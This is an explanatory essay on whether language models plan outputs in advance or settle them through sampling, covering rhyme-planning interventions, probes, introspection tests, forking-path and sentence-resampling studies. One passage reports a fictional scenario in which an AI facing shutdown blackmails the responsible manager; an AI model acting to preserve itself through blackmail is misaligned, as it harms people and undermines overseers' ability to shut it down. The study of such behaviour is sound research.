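Song and colleagues suggest that language models may implicitly learn potential functions instead of general sets of rules and strategies. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody changed a potential inside a model to see whether its choices changed. A much simpler process also satisfies detailed balance exactly. Suppose a model draws the next word from a fixed list of probabilities, regardless of the current word. Then P(f → g) / P(g → f) is the probability of g divided by the probability of f,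 and V(f) is minus the logarithm of f's probability. The effective information of the current word about the next would be zero.

The counts for Claude are close to this extreme. They give an effective information of about 0.2 bits, out of a possible 2.6 for the six words in the table of counts, if a failed attempt leaves the agent at its current word. The starting word matters somewhat, since BUZZY led to TURKEY 1,254 times and PERSONAL never did. But most of the regularity is that Claude goes to ATTITUDE from almost anywhere, which would look the same whether a goal or a strong habit caused it.

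## Internal states that steer the output

Researchers who can read and change a model's activations can test for a goal better than by counting the words the model produces, which can't distinguish a goal from a strong habit. They look for a state that represents something the model hasn't written yet, change that state, and check whether the later text changes as predicted.

### Rhyme words that are active before the line begins

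Rhyming couplets suit this test because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. A model could write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the last word early and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied which of these happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

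The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They traced which features activated which others, then tested these connections by turning features up or down in Haiku itself.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku with greedy decoding wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" helped activate them. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* adds that suppressing the rhyming feature gave "jaguar", which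 doesn't rhyme.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They activated other features that make comparisons more likely, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

The researchers also intervened on one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" from another poem. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

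In a broader test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads up to the new word. Other lines fit less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the printed examples counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injected state may carry the idea of the animal more than the exact word.

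Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or Haiku doesn't always plan. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample of successes, because their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The poems therefore show that Haiku can choose an end word early, but not how often it does.

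### Information that is present but unused

An easier way to look for plans is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the rhyme word from the activations at the newline, those activations contain information about the rhyme, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning.

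Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both kinds of test to three families of open models. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the newline, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than such guessing would. In the largest model of each family, the newline probes also did better than probes at the first token of the new line, by up to 38 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B.

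Ma and Rui then ran interchange interventions, replacing the state at one token with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The token was either the newline or the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the state at every layer. Each figure is based on 100 samples.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
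|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B is the only model in which the newline matters much. Its two figures add up to more than 100% because the newline gets its information from the last word, so changing the last word changes both. Copying one layer at a time showed that the last word's state determines the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, and the newline's state determines it after that, with a peak effect of 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer from the last word to the newline to five attention heads, which are separate units within the attention mechanism.

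In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, probes could decode the rhyme at the newline, but changing that state had almost no effect on the output. This is probably because the newline routinely picks up information from the word before it, while later tokens get the rhyme directly from that word. With probes alone, all three large models would have appeared to have the same kind of plan.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found a similar gap in smaller models. In one experiment, Jacopin had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line of a poem while injecting a feature for a word such as "around" at the newline before it. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change to match it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

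That test might have failed because the injected features were the wrong ones. Jacopin had picked them for the words they push the model to output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from a finished line. So Jacopin also copied the newline's whole state between paired poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the intervention. That difference could easily be chance. The copied states differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word. The experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines.

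Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Haiku result, not a refutation, because Gemma 2 2B is much smaller than Haiku. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-27B uses the newline and Llama-3 70B, with more than twice as many weights, makes almost no use of it.

Despite these negative results, changing the last word's state in the larger models redirects the rhyme in most samples, so the rhyme has a cause inside the network and is not just a product of sampling noise. That cause may be fairly simple, because copying the state at every layer is nearly the same as changing the word in the prompt. A model that attends to "fright" when it needs a rhyme doesn't have to select "night" in advance.

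### Writing towards a word

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter definition of planning, with two conditions. A state must cause the model to output a particular later word or concept, and it must cause the model to first write something that it will fit. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might already have a state for "Austin", but the next word, "is", would follow whatever the capital was, so that state would meet only the first condition.

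The right choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" needs to write "an" first, although "a" is more common in English. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

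A language model can have features for a planned word at the token before the article "a" or "an". Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Where the right answer was "a", neither switching off the planned-word features nor multiplying them had much effect, perhaps because the model needs no plan to choose the more common article.

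The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often go together. To check, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were then much weaker, so much of the influence normally passes through other features, including ones for choosing between "a" and "an".

Longer plans were harder to find. For rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the old rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the rhyme didn't seem to prepare for it. With the boost on, the models were as likely to end a line with the new rhyme when the earlier words had been written without the boost as when they had been written with it. In a small minority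 of couplets, some features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme normally did. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and in Gemma3 27B, the model in which Ma and Rui found their effect.

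To test whether the model prepares for a rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text mentioned a rhyme. This suggests that the remaining words lead towards it. Hanna and Ameisen's test kept the first line and the intervention in place, which could have masked a weak effect on those words that Maar and colleagues' test could detect.

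The two groups also disagree about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, but they count it as planning when the model reads the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues had found something more specific in Haiku: features for individual end words were active before the line began.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the researchers classed the line as improvised. The same model met their criteria for planning on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which required a "1" near the end of the command. When the researchers suppressed features for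 "1" several tokens earlier, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its test.

This is weaker evidence than the "green" poems. Many kinds of damage could have made the model close the bracket, and once it has, the "1" will be missing regardless of the cause. Damage is a much less plausible explanation when a replacement produces a new word that the researchers predicted.

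### How large the shifts are

All of these interventions change the probabilities from which the software draws tokens, but the random draw still affects the result. Ma and Rui's 63% for Gemma-3-27B is an average over five pairs of poems with 20 samples each, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. So the same edit to the same poem redirected some samples and not others.

Maar and colleagues give logits for a few individual words in Gemma2 9B. One couplet begins with a house built of "reddish brick", and the second line starts "And stood for years, enduring". Normally the first token of "every trick" has a logit 2.6 higher than the first token of "sun and rain". Steering the newline towards a rhyme with "rain" puts "sun" 5.48 ahead. Counting only those two tokens at temperature 1, the chance of "sun" rises from about 7% to 99.6%, two words before the rhyme. In another couplet,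 the chance of the steered continuation rises from 0.7% to 72%, so sampling still has more influence on the outcome there. The researchers chose places where steering had a large effect, so these sizes aren't typical.

Most of the shift in these examples passes through two attention heads. Maar and colleagues recovered between 59% and 93% of the change in logits by giving only these heads the activations they would have had under steering, without steering the newline itself.

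Ratios can make a small change in probability look large. In one of Jacopin's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, an intervention just before the rhyme made the target word 33,860 times more likely. Its original probability was about 0.00000027, so even after the increase it would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 samples. Jacopin recommends reporting the probability before and after, along with what the model writes.

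### When the model disowns a word

A word can also appear without any state that favoured it. Suppose the refund assistant gives "approve" a 99% chance, but sampling picks "deny". That "deny" is an accident in the sense that the network's computation strongly favoured "approve". Once in the text, however, it is the same token as a "deny" that the network had strongly favoured. Any trace of the difference is in the activations at earlier tokens, which the model can still access through attention.

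*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use that trace. Lindsey imitated an extreme accident by writing part of the model's answer himself, a technique called prefilling. In his example, he made Claude Opus 4.1 answer "bread", a word that didn't fit the conversation. In its next reply, the model described the word as an accident.

He then repeated the conversation with the same text, but added a pattern for the concept "bread" to the model's activations at tokens before the prefilled answer. He had obtained this pattern by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. This time the model accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in some other Claude models.

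The visible text was identical, so the change in the model's account must have come from its activations. A word can therefore be called intended, rather than accidental, in the limited sense that an earlier state favoured it. The model can sometimes use that state when it later explains the word.

But the second account was false. The model hadn't produced "bread" in either conversation, and it claimed the word as its own only because Lindsey had inserted the concept. A model's claim to have meant a word can therefore depend on its earlier internal states and still be wrong about where the word came from.

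The model may also be registering only that the word fits what came before, which is simpler than checking an intention. If the user had been talking about baking, "bread" would have seemed less out of place, and planting the concept may have a similar effect. Another of Lindsey's experiments counts somewhat against this. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, and the model could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly. So models don't simply mistake injected concepts for text. However, the prefill effect peaked at an earlier layer than the effects in two of his other experiments, which suggests a different mechanism.

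Lindsey warns that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrowly specialised, and that failures of introspection are the norm. In his main experiment, he told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought.

Concept injection is also unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. A more natural test would sample words to which the model had assigned a probability of 1%, 10% or 50%, then check whether it more often labels the less likely ones as unintended. This would show whether its reports track the probabilities it had assigned, without injecting a concept.

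### States that the model is ready to put into words

The rhyme and prefill experiments track one concept at a time. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues looked for all the concepts a model is ready to express at a given moment, whether or not it goes on to express them (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). They used the Jacobian lens, named after the table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures an activation's effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

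The lens labels a pattern of activations "France" if a small push along that pattern tends to make the model more likely to mention France later. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such patterns the J-space and locate it in a band of middle layers. They report that the model can describe what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it on request and keep it there, and use the space to work through steps of a problem without writing them out.

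The lens selects patterns for their effect on outputs, so we would expect that a "France" pattern can lead to the word "France". The findings about reasoning are more informative. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A pattern that only pushed the model to output "France" wouldn't explain how it arrives at "Paris" or "euro". According to the same summary, these patterns causally mediate the model's performance on such tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than other representations.

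The researchers also prevented Claude from using the J-space. It still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. General damage is a less likely explanation, because it should have harmed fluent writing too, but hard tasks could still be easier to disrupt. The best comparison would be an equally large disruption outside the J-space that left multi-step reasoning intact.

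Outside discussion has centred on the comparison with the brain. Global workspace theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate thought while the rest stays unconscious. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop a leading version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey during the study and that the study changed partly in response, so their commentary is closer to a peer review than to an independent test.

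Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, argues that the results show neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. The causal claim doesn't depend on that question, because a "France" pattern could serve as a step in the model's reasoning whether or not anything in the model is conscious of it.

The averaging is a more serious limitation when explaining a single decision. A pattern that usually leads to "France" may do something else, or nothing, in a particular conversation. A researcher can use the lens to identify a concept that may have been active when the refund assistant wrote "deny", but would still have to change that concept in the same conversation and compare the probabilities to find out whether it affected the verdict.

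## Long outputs: settled in advance or by a sampled token

In a couplet, the planned rhyme is only a few words away, but a model that reasons in writing may sample thousands of tokens before it gives its answer. Most of those tokens affect only the wording. But each one influences the text that follows, so a token that changes the argument can also change the answer.

Suppose the refund assistant has written "The jacket arrived 30 days ago, which is" and the next token will be "inside" with a probability of 60% or "outside" with a probability of 40%. After "inside", 95% of completions end in approval, and after "outside" only 10% do. The chance of approval is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% until this token is sampled, which moves it to 95% or 10%. By the time the assistant writes "deny", that word may have a probability of nearly 100%, even though the outcome depended mostly on a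 60/40 draw several sentences earlier.

### Resampling a text at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, apply this calculation to every position in a text. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from a single answer, the base path. At each position t, they take up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5%, have the model complete the text 30 times after each, and record the final answers. This gives the outcome distribution:

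o(t) = Σ P(w | text before t) · o(t, w)

The sum runs over the tokens w, and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers among the completions that continue with w. In the refund example, o(t, "inside") is 95% approval and 5% denial, and o(t) is 61% approval and 39% denial. A token is a forking token if replacing it with another likely token greatly changes the outcome distribution.

To find forks automatically, they measure how far o(t) has moved from its value at the start of the text, which gives a single curve. They then use a statistical model to fit straight segments to the curve and estimate where it breaks. They count a text as having a change point if the Bayes factor for at least one break over none is above 9.

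Change points show only what happened along the base path. A survival analysis estimates the chance that ordinary sampling would have left that path. At each position, the researchers add up the probabilities of all tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set threshold, then calculate the chance of avoiding every such token until the end. Small risks accumulate, so a text with 30 positions with a 5% risk each has a survival rate of 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

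They tested GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths, open answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge questions, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
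| Questions that chain several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Averaged over the tasks, 29% of texts had a change point. In most of the others, according to Bigelow and colleagues, one answer stayed highly probable from beginning to end.

The low survival rates are hard to reconcile with that. If 99 of 100 runs end in approval, at most 2 in 100 can pass through a point where approval has only an even chance, because half of those runs would end in denial. A model that is confident from the start therefore can't have many likely forks, yet the coin task has no change points and a survival rate of only 0.20. The weighting may partly explain the low rates. As published, the method weights each sampled completion by its probability, although likely completions already appear more often in the sample. These weights can differ by factors of thousands,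 so one or two completions may dominate an estimate and make a token that barely affects the outcome look like a fork.

The individual examples are more convincing. In one, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, nearly all completions ended with Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that token led to a completely different outcome distribution. An estimate of the model's confidence would be about 40% from the first token and about 100% from the last.

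This base path came from greedy decoding, so "Mia" was the most likely next token and not a random draw. Yet completions sampled from the start ended in "Robin Tunney" more often than in any other answer. With sampling, the token drawn at that point would largely determine which of the two actresses the answer named.

Other forks occurred at tokens that seem unrelated to the answer. In one maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by". Bigelow and colleagues say such forks might mean that language models' final answers are in effect settled as each token is sampled, rather than planned in advance. They add that a person telling a story who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake is unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might.

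This fits the Tunney example, but a fork doesn't rule out a plan. A model may have prepared for one answer and dropped it when the sampler produced a token inconsistent with it. It may also have prepared for two answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the line.

Not every uncertain token is a fork. A simple way to look for forks is to find positions with high entropy, where the probability is spread over several tokens, but the candidates there are often synonyms. The assistant may be evenly split between "refund" and "reimbursement" with no effect on the verdict, while sampling "outside" elsewhere, at a probability of 5%, could reverse it. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, treat forking tokens as markers of decision points, but report that under some training methods these tend to be generic connectors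 such as "but" and "because", and resampling is needed to tell whether a particular "but" affects the answer.

### Reading the coming outcome from hidden states

If a model's activations already contain information about where the text is heading, a probe should be able to predict the outcome distribution without resampling. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this by training probes on Llama-3.2 3B Instruct with ten maths questions. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, while probes on Llama's own activations reduced it to 0.11.

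For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. These probes had an error of 0.19. Gemma doesn't share Llama's internal states, so most of what the probes used was available from the text itself. The remaining difference suggests that Llama's states contain additional information about its own future answers. However, the researchers tested the probes on held-out tokens, not on new questions, and neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar outcome distributions.

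They also tried to steer Llama towards a chosen answer. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The cost was 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted sharply towards "3% loss".

They steered the model using the difference between its average activations in runs that ended in "3% profit" and in runs that didn't, as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. They added this difference from a chosen token onwards and sampled ten continuations. Steering worked fairly well at tokens before "loss" and hardly at all afterwards. Across positions, its success correlated moderately (0.57, on logarithmic scales) with the probability that the model would have given the target answer without steering.

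Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer. The result is tentative because it rests on only four examples, but it suggests that the word "loss" had become a cause that the intervention couldn't easily override. If a probe predicts 61% approval before a draw, it has found the model's current odds, and the outcome still depends on the draw.

### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

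A model's answer could also be settled before it writes the first word of its reasoning. Researchers usually test this with probes at the end of the prompt and report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' choice of whether to call a tool, such as a search function. For two open reasoning models on two sets of requests, the best probes predicted this choice with scores above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. More than 80% of the early predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning, and that later probe almost always predicted what the model then did.

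Such scores depend heavily on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 or higher for five small models on spotting anachronisms and on a social task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning improved the models' answers most on deduction.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared probes with a second language model used to detect whether the reasoning so far had indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the final answer well before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions.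 For GPT-OSS, the corresponding differences were 0.435 and 0.227.

However, a probe can correctly predict what a model will do before the model has decided. For example, if none of the available tools can do what the user asks, a probe may detect the mismatch in the prompt, while the model may act on it only after reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that predicts from the first step whether the reasoning will succeed, with a score of 0.787. The probe may partly be detecting which questions are hard, and the paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

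In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), a lens on the small model Gemma-3-4B-it ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written the intermediate step, "Australia". This is closer to a stored answer, because the lens picks out the answer word itself. But the later output may not depend on that early answer, as with the rhymes that probes could read.

The probe may also be detecting a future word other than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations in Qwen3.5-4B, taken just before its reasoning named a wrong candidate. The probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time, while the one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. So an ordinary answer probe often succeeds just before the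 answer appears because the model is about to write that word. In Qwen3-8B, with other questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention.

Some decisions can be read from a model's activations only at the end of its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, reports probe scores of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone. The score rose to 0.976 at the end, but by then the activations may just reflect a conclusion the model has written down.

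Interventions are better evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues added or subtracted a pattern that separated tool calls from other replies. At the highest strength, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions about whether to call a tool, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A pattern of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it gave an argument for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

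So this pattern influences the decision. But the researchers applied it before and throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the state before the first token determines the decision. To test that, they would have to change only that state.

### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a model's written reasoning where the answer becomes fixed. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and it came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the task. In Gemma-4-26B, the largest jump came only 13–23% of the way through.

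The researchers then altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump and cut off the rest, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump and left the earlier part intact. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the researchers go too far in calling the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer.

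They had also left out every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, so the results can't show how often an answer is ready from the start. In the cases they kept, many runs passed through other confident guesses before the final one. Separate runs on the same maths problem tended to share these guesses, with a typical overlap between two runs of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. So although the software drew the words at random, the model and the problem largely determined which answers came up.

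### Resampling whole sentences

Forcing an early answer shows what the model would say now, which may differ from where its reasoning is heading. A model may have chosen a method that will certainly lead to the right answer but not yet have done the calculation. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the reasoning continue. They removed a sentence, had the model write on from that point 100 times, and kept the runs in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the answers with and without it:

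importance = Σ P(answer | replaced) · log [P(answer | replaced) / P(answer | kept)]

If the refund assistant approves 95% of the time after a certain sentence and 60% of the time after its replacements, that sentence's importance is 0.6 × log(0.60/0.95) + 0.4 × log(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.56.

One study examined 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When the researchers forced the model to answer partway through a solution, calculations seemed to matter most. When they instead resampled a sentence and let the model continue from there, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or reconsidered something earlier. The calculations often followed from a plan the model had already written, so replacing a calculation changed little.

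Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because the model can express the same idea later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the text. In their fictional scenario, an AI system learns that a company will shut it down and can blackmail the manager responsible. Sentences about the system's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome near even odds. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and mattered more.

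This is evidence that the survival sentences weren't causing the blackmail, but it doesn't rule out an unwritten goal that led to both. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the model's internal states.

Their study of job applications is closer to the refund case. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The researchers chose eight prompts on which its answer varied between runs, averaging 46% "yes". For a given prompt, the draws therefore determined which runs ended in "yes". But the sentences the model happened to write had consistent effects. For example, "no" was more likely when the model remarked that an earlier job was more senior, or when it mentioned certain irrelevant strengths, such as speaking two languages.

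The candidate's name also affected which sentences appeared. The researchers tested each résumé with names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. In a statistical model, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. So a cause that the reasoning hardly ever mentions can affect the decision by changing the probabilities at many sampling steps.

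Misleading hints worked similarly. The researchers selected questions on which a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" had made a model more likely to give that wrong answer. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint, copied its opening sentences under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. So there may be no single forking token, even when the text as a whole leads the model to a different answer.

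### Twenty questions

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a simple way to test whether a language model has made a choice that it hasn't written down. The user asks the model to think of an object, tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates the model's final reply, the model may name a different object each time, and each may fit all its earlier answers.

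Each rerun starts from the same text, so the model's internal state is also the same, apart from rounding. If that state determined a single object, the object's name would get nearly all the probability and the reruns would agree, just as a person who had chosen an object would give the same answer every time. When the reruns disagree, the model had not settled on an object, even if it began the game by writing that it had one in mind. Its earlier answers had only narrowed the range, for instance to a cat in 50% of reruns, a fox in 30% and a badger in 20%.

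If a model in a guessing game names an elephant on every rerun, that doesn't show when it chose the elephant. It may have chosen at the start, or "elephant" may just be the most likely word once the user asks for the answer. To find out which, a researcher could replace the model's internal pattern for "elephant" with one for "penguin" before the first question. If the model had chosen an elephant and was using that choice, its answer to "Does it have four legs?" should change from yes to no.

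Written reasoning can affect a model's later answers even if the user never sees it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest a hidden chain of thought as a possible exception to their claim that models decide as they go. If the model writes "I will choose the fox" in its hidden reasoning, a random draw may have picked the fox, but later answers can depend on that sentence. Rerunning the last step should then give "fox" nearly every time. For this to happen, the software must keep the reasoning in the model's input for later turns. If it deletes the reasoning after each reply, the model's input contains only the visible conversation.

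Some experimental models reason in internal states that they pass from step to step without turning them into words. In principle, they could keep a choice that never appears in any text. But *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of such models, cautions that an answer that can be read early can still change.

### Telling the cases apart

If a model makes a decision before sampling begins, repeated runs from the same prompt should mostly reach the same outcome. When the refund assistant approves a request in 99 of 100 fresh runs, sampling has little influence on the verdict, but the model may not have reached that verdict before the first token. Nearly every run of a long sum may give the same total because each run does the addition correctly. To show that the model has already decided, a researcher has to change an internal state before the first token, leave everything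 after it alone, and find that the verdict changes as predicted.

When sampling settles a decision, the outcome distribution stays spread out until a particular token or series of tokens, then shifts. In the refund example, the chance of approval goes from 61% to either 95% or 10%. Two runs that were identical up to "which is" can end differently. Their internal states before the draw explain why the odds were about 60 to 40 and why the next word mattered so much, but they can't explain the different endings, because they were the same in both runs.

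The sampled word has settled the decision if the verdict usually stays the same when the later text varies. After "outside", 90% of completions end in denial, so the word usually determines the verdict, even though the later wording can differ in thousands of ways. In the other 10%, the assistant may reread the order date and correct itself. If half of the completions did that, the word would not have settled the verdict.

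Once the model has kept the decision, it is correct to say that, in that run, it denied the refund because it had concluded that the purchase was outside the window. Changing the conclusion to "inside" would usually have changed the verdict. The random draw of a token explains why this run reached that conclusion when another run on the same request did not.

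## How much behaviour varies from run to run

If two runs on the same refund request can end differently, one transcript can't show whether its decision was typical or a fluke. Repeating the request many times separates the part of the behaviour that stays the same from the part that varies. How large each part looks depends on what we count as the same behaviour.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

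Exact wording is a poor test of consistency because it nearly always changes from run to run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeatedly gave the same tasks to agents, which are language models that operate other programs. Fewer than 5% of their written outputs matched exactly, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order.

In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a measure in *Nature* that ignores such differences, called semantic entropy. They wanted to detect confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines as arbitrary and incorrect generations. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

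1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, treating each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose the refund assistant writes ten replies, all worded differently. Nine approve the request and one denies it. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Grouping the replies by meaning lowers it to 0.33. An even split between approvals and denials would give 0.69.

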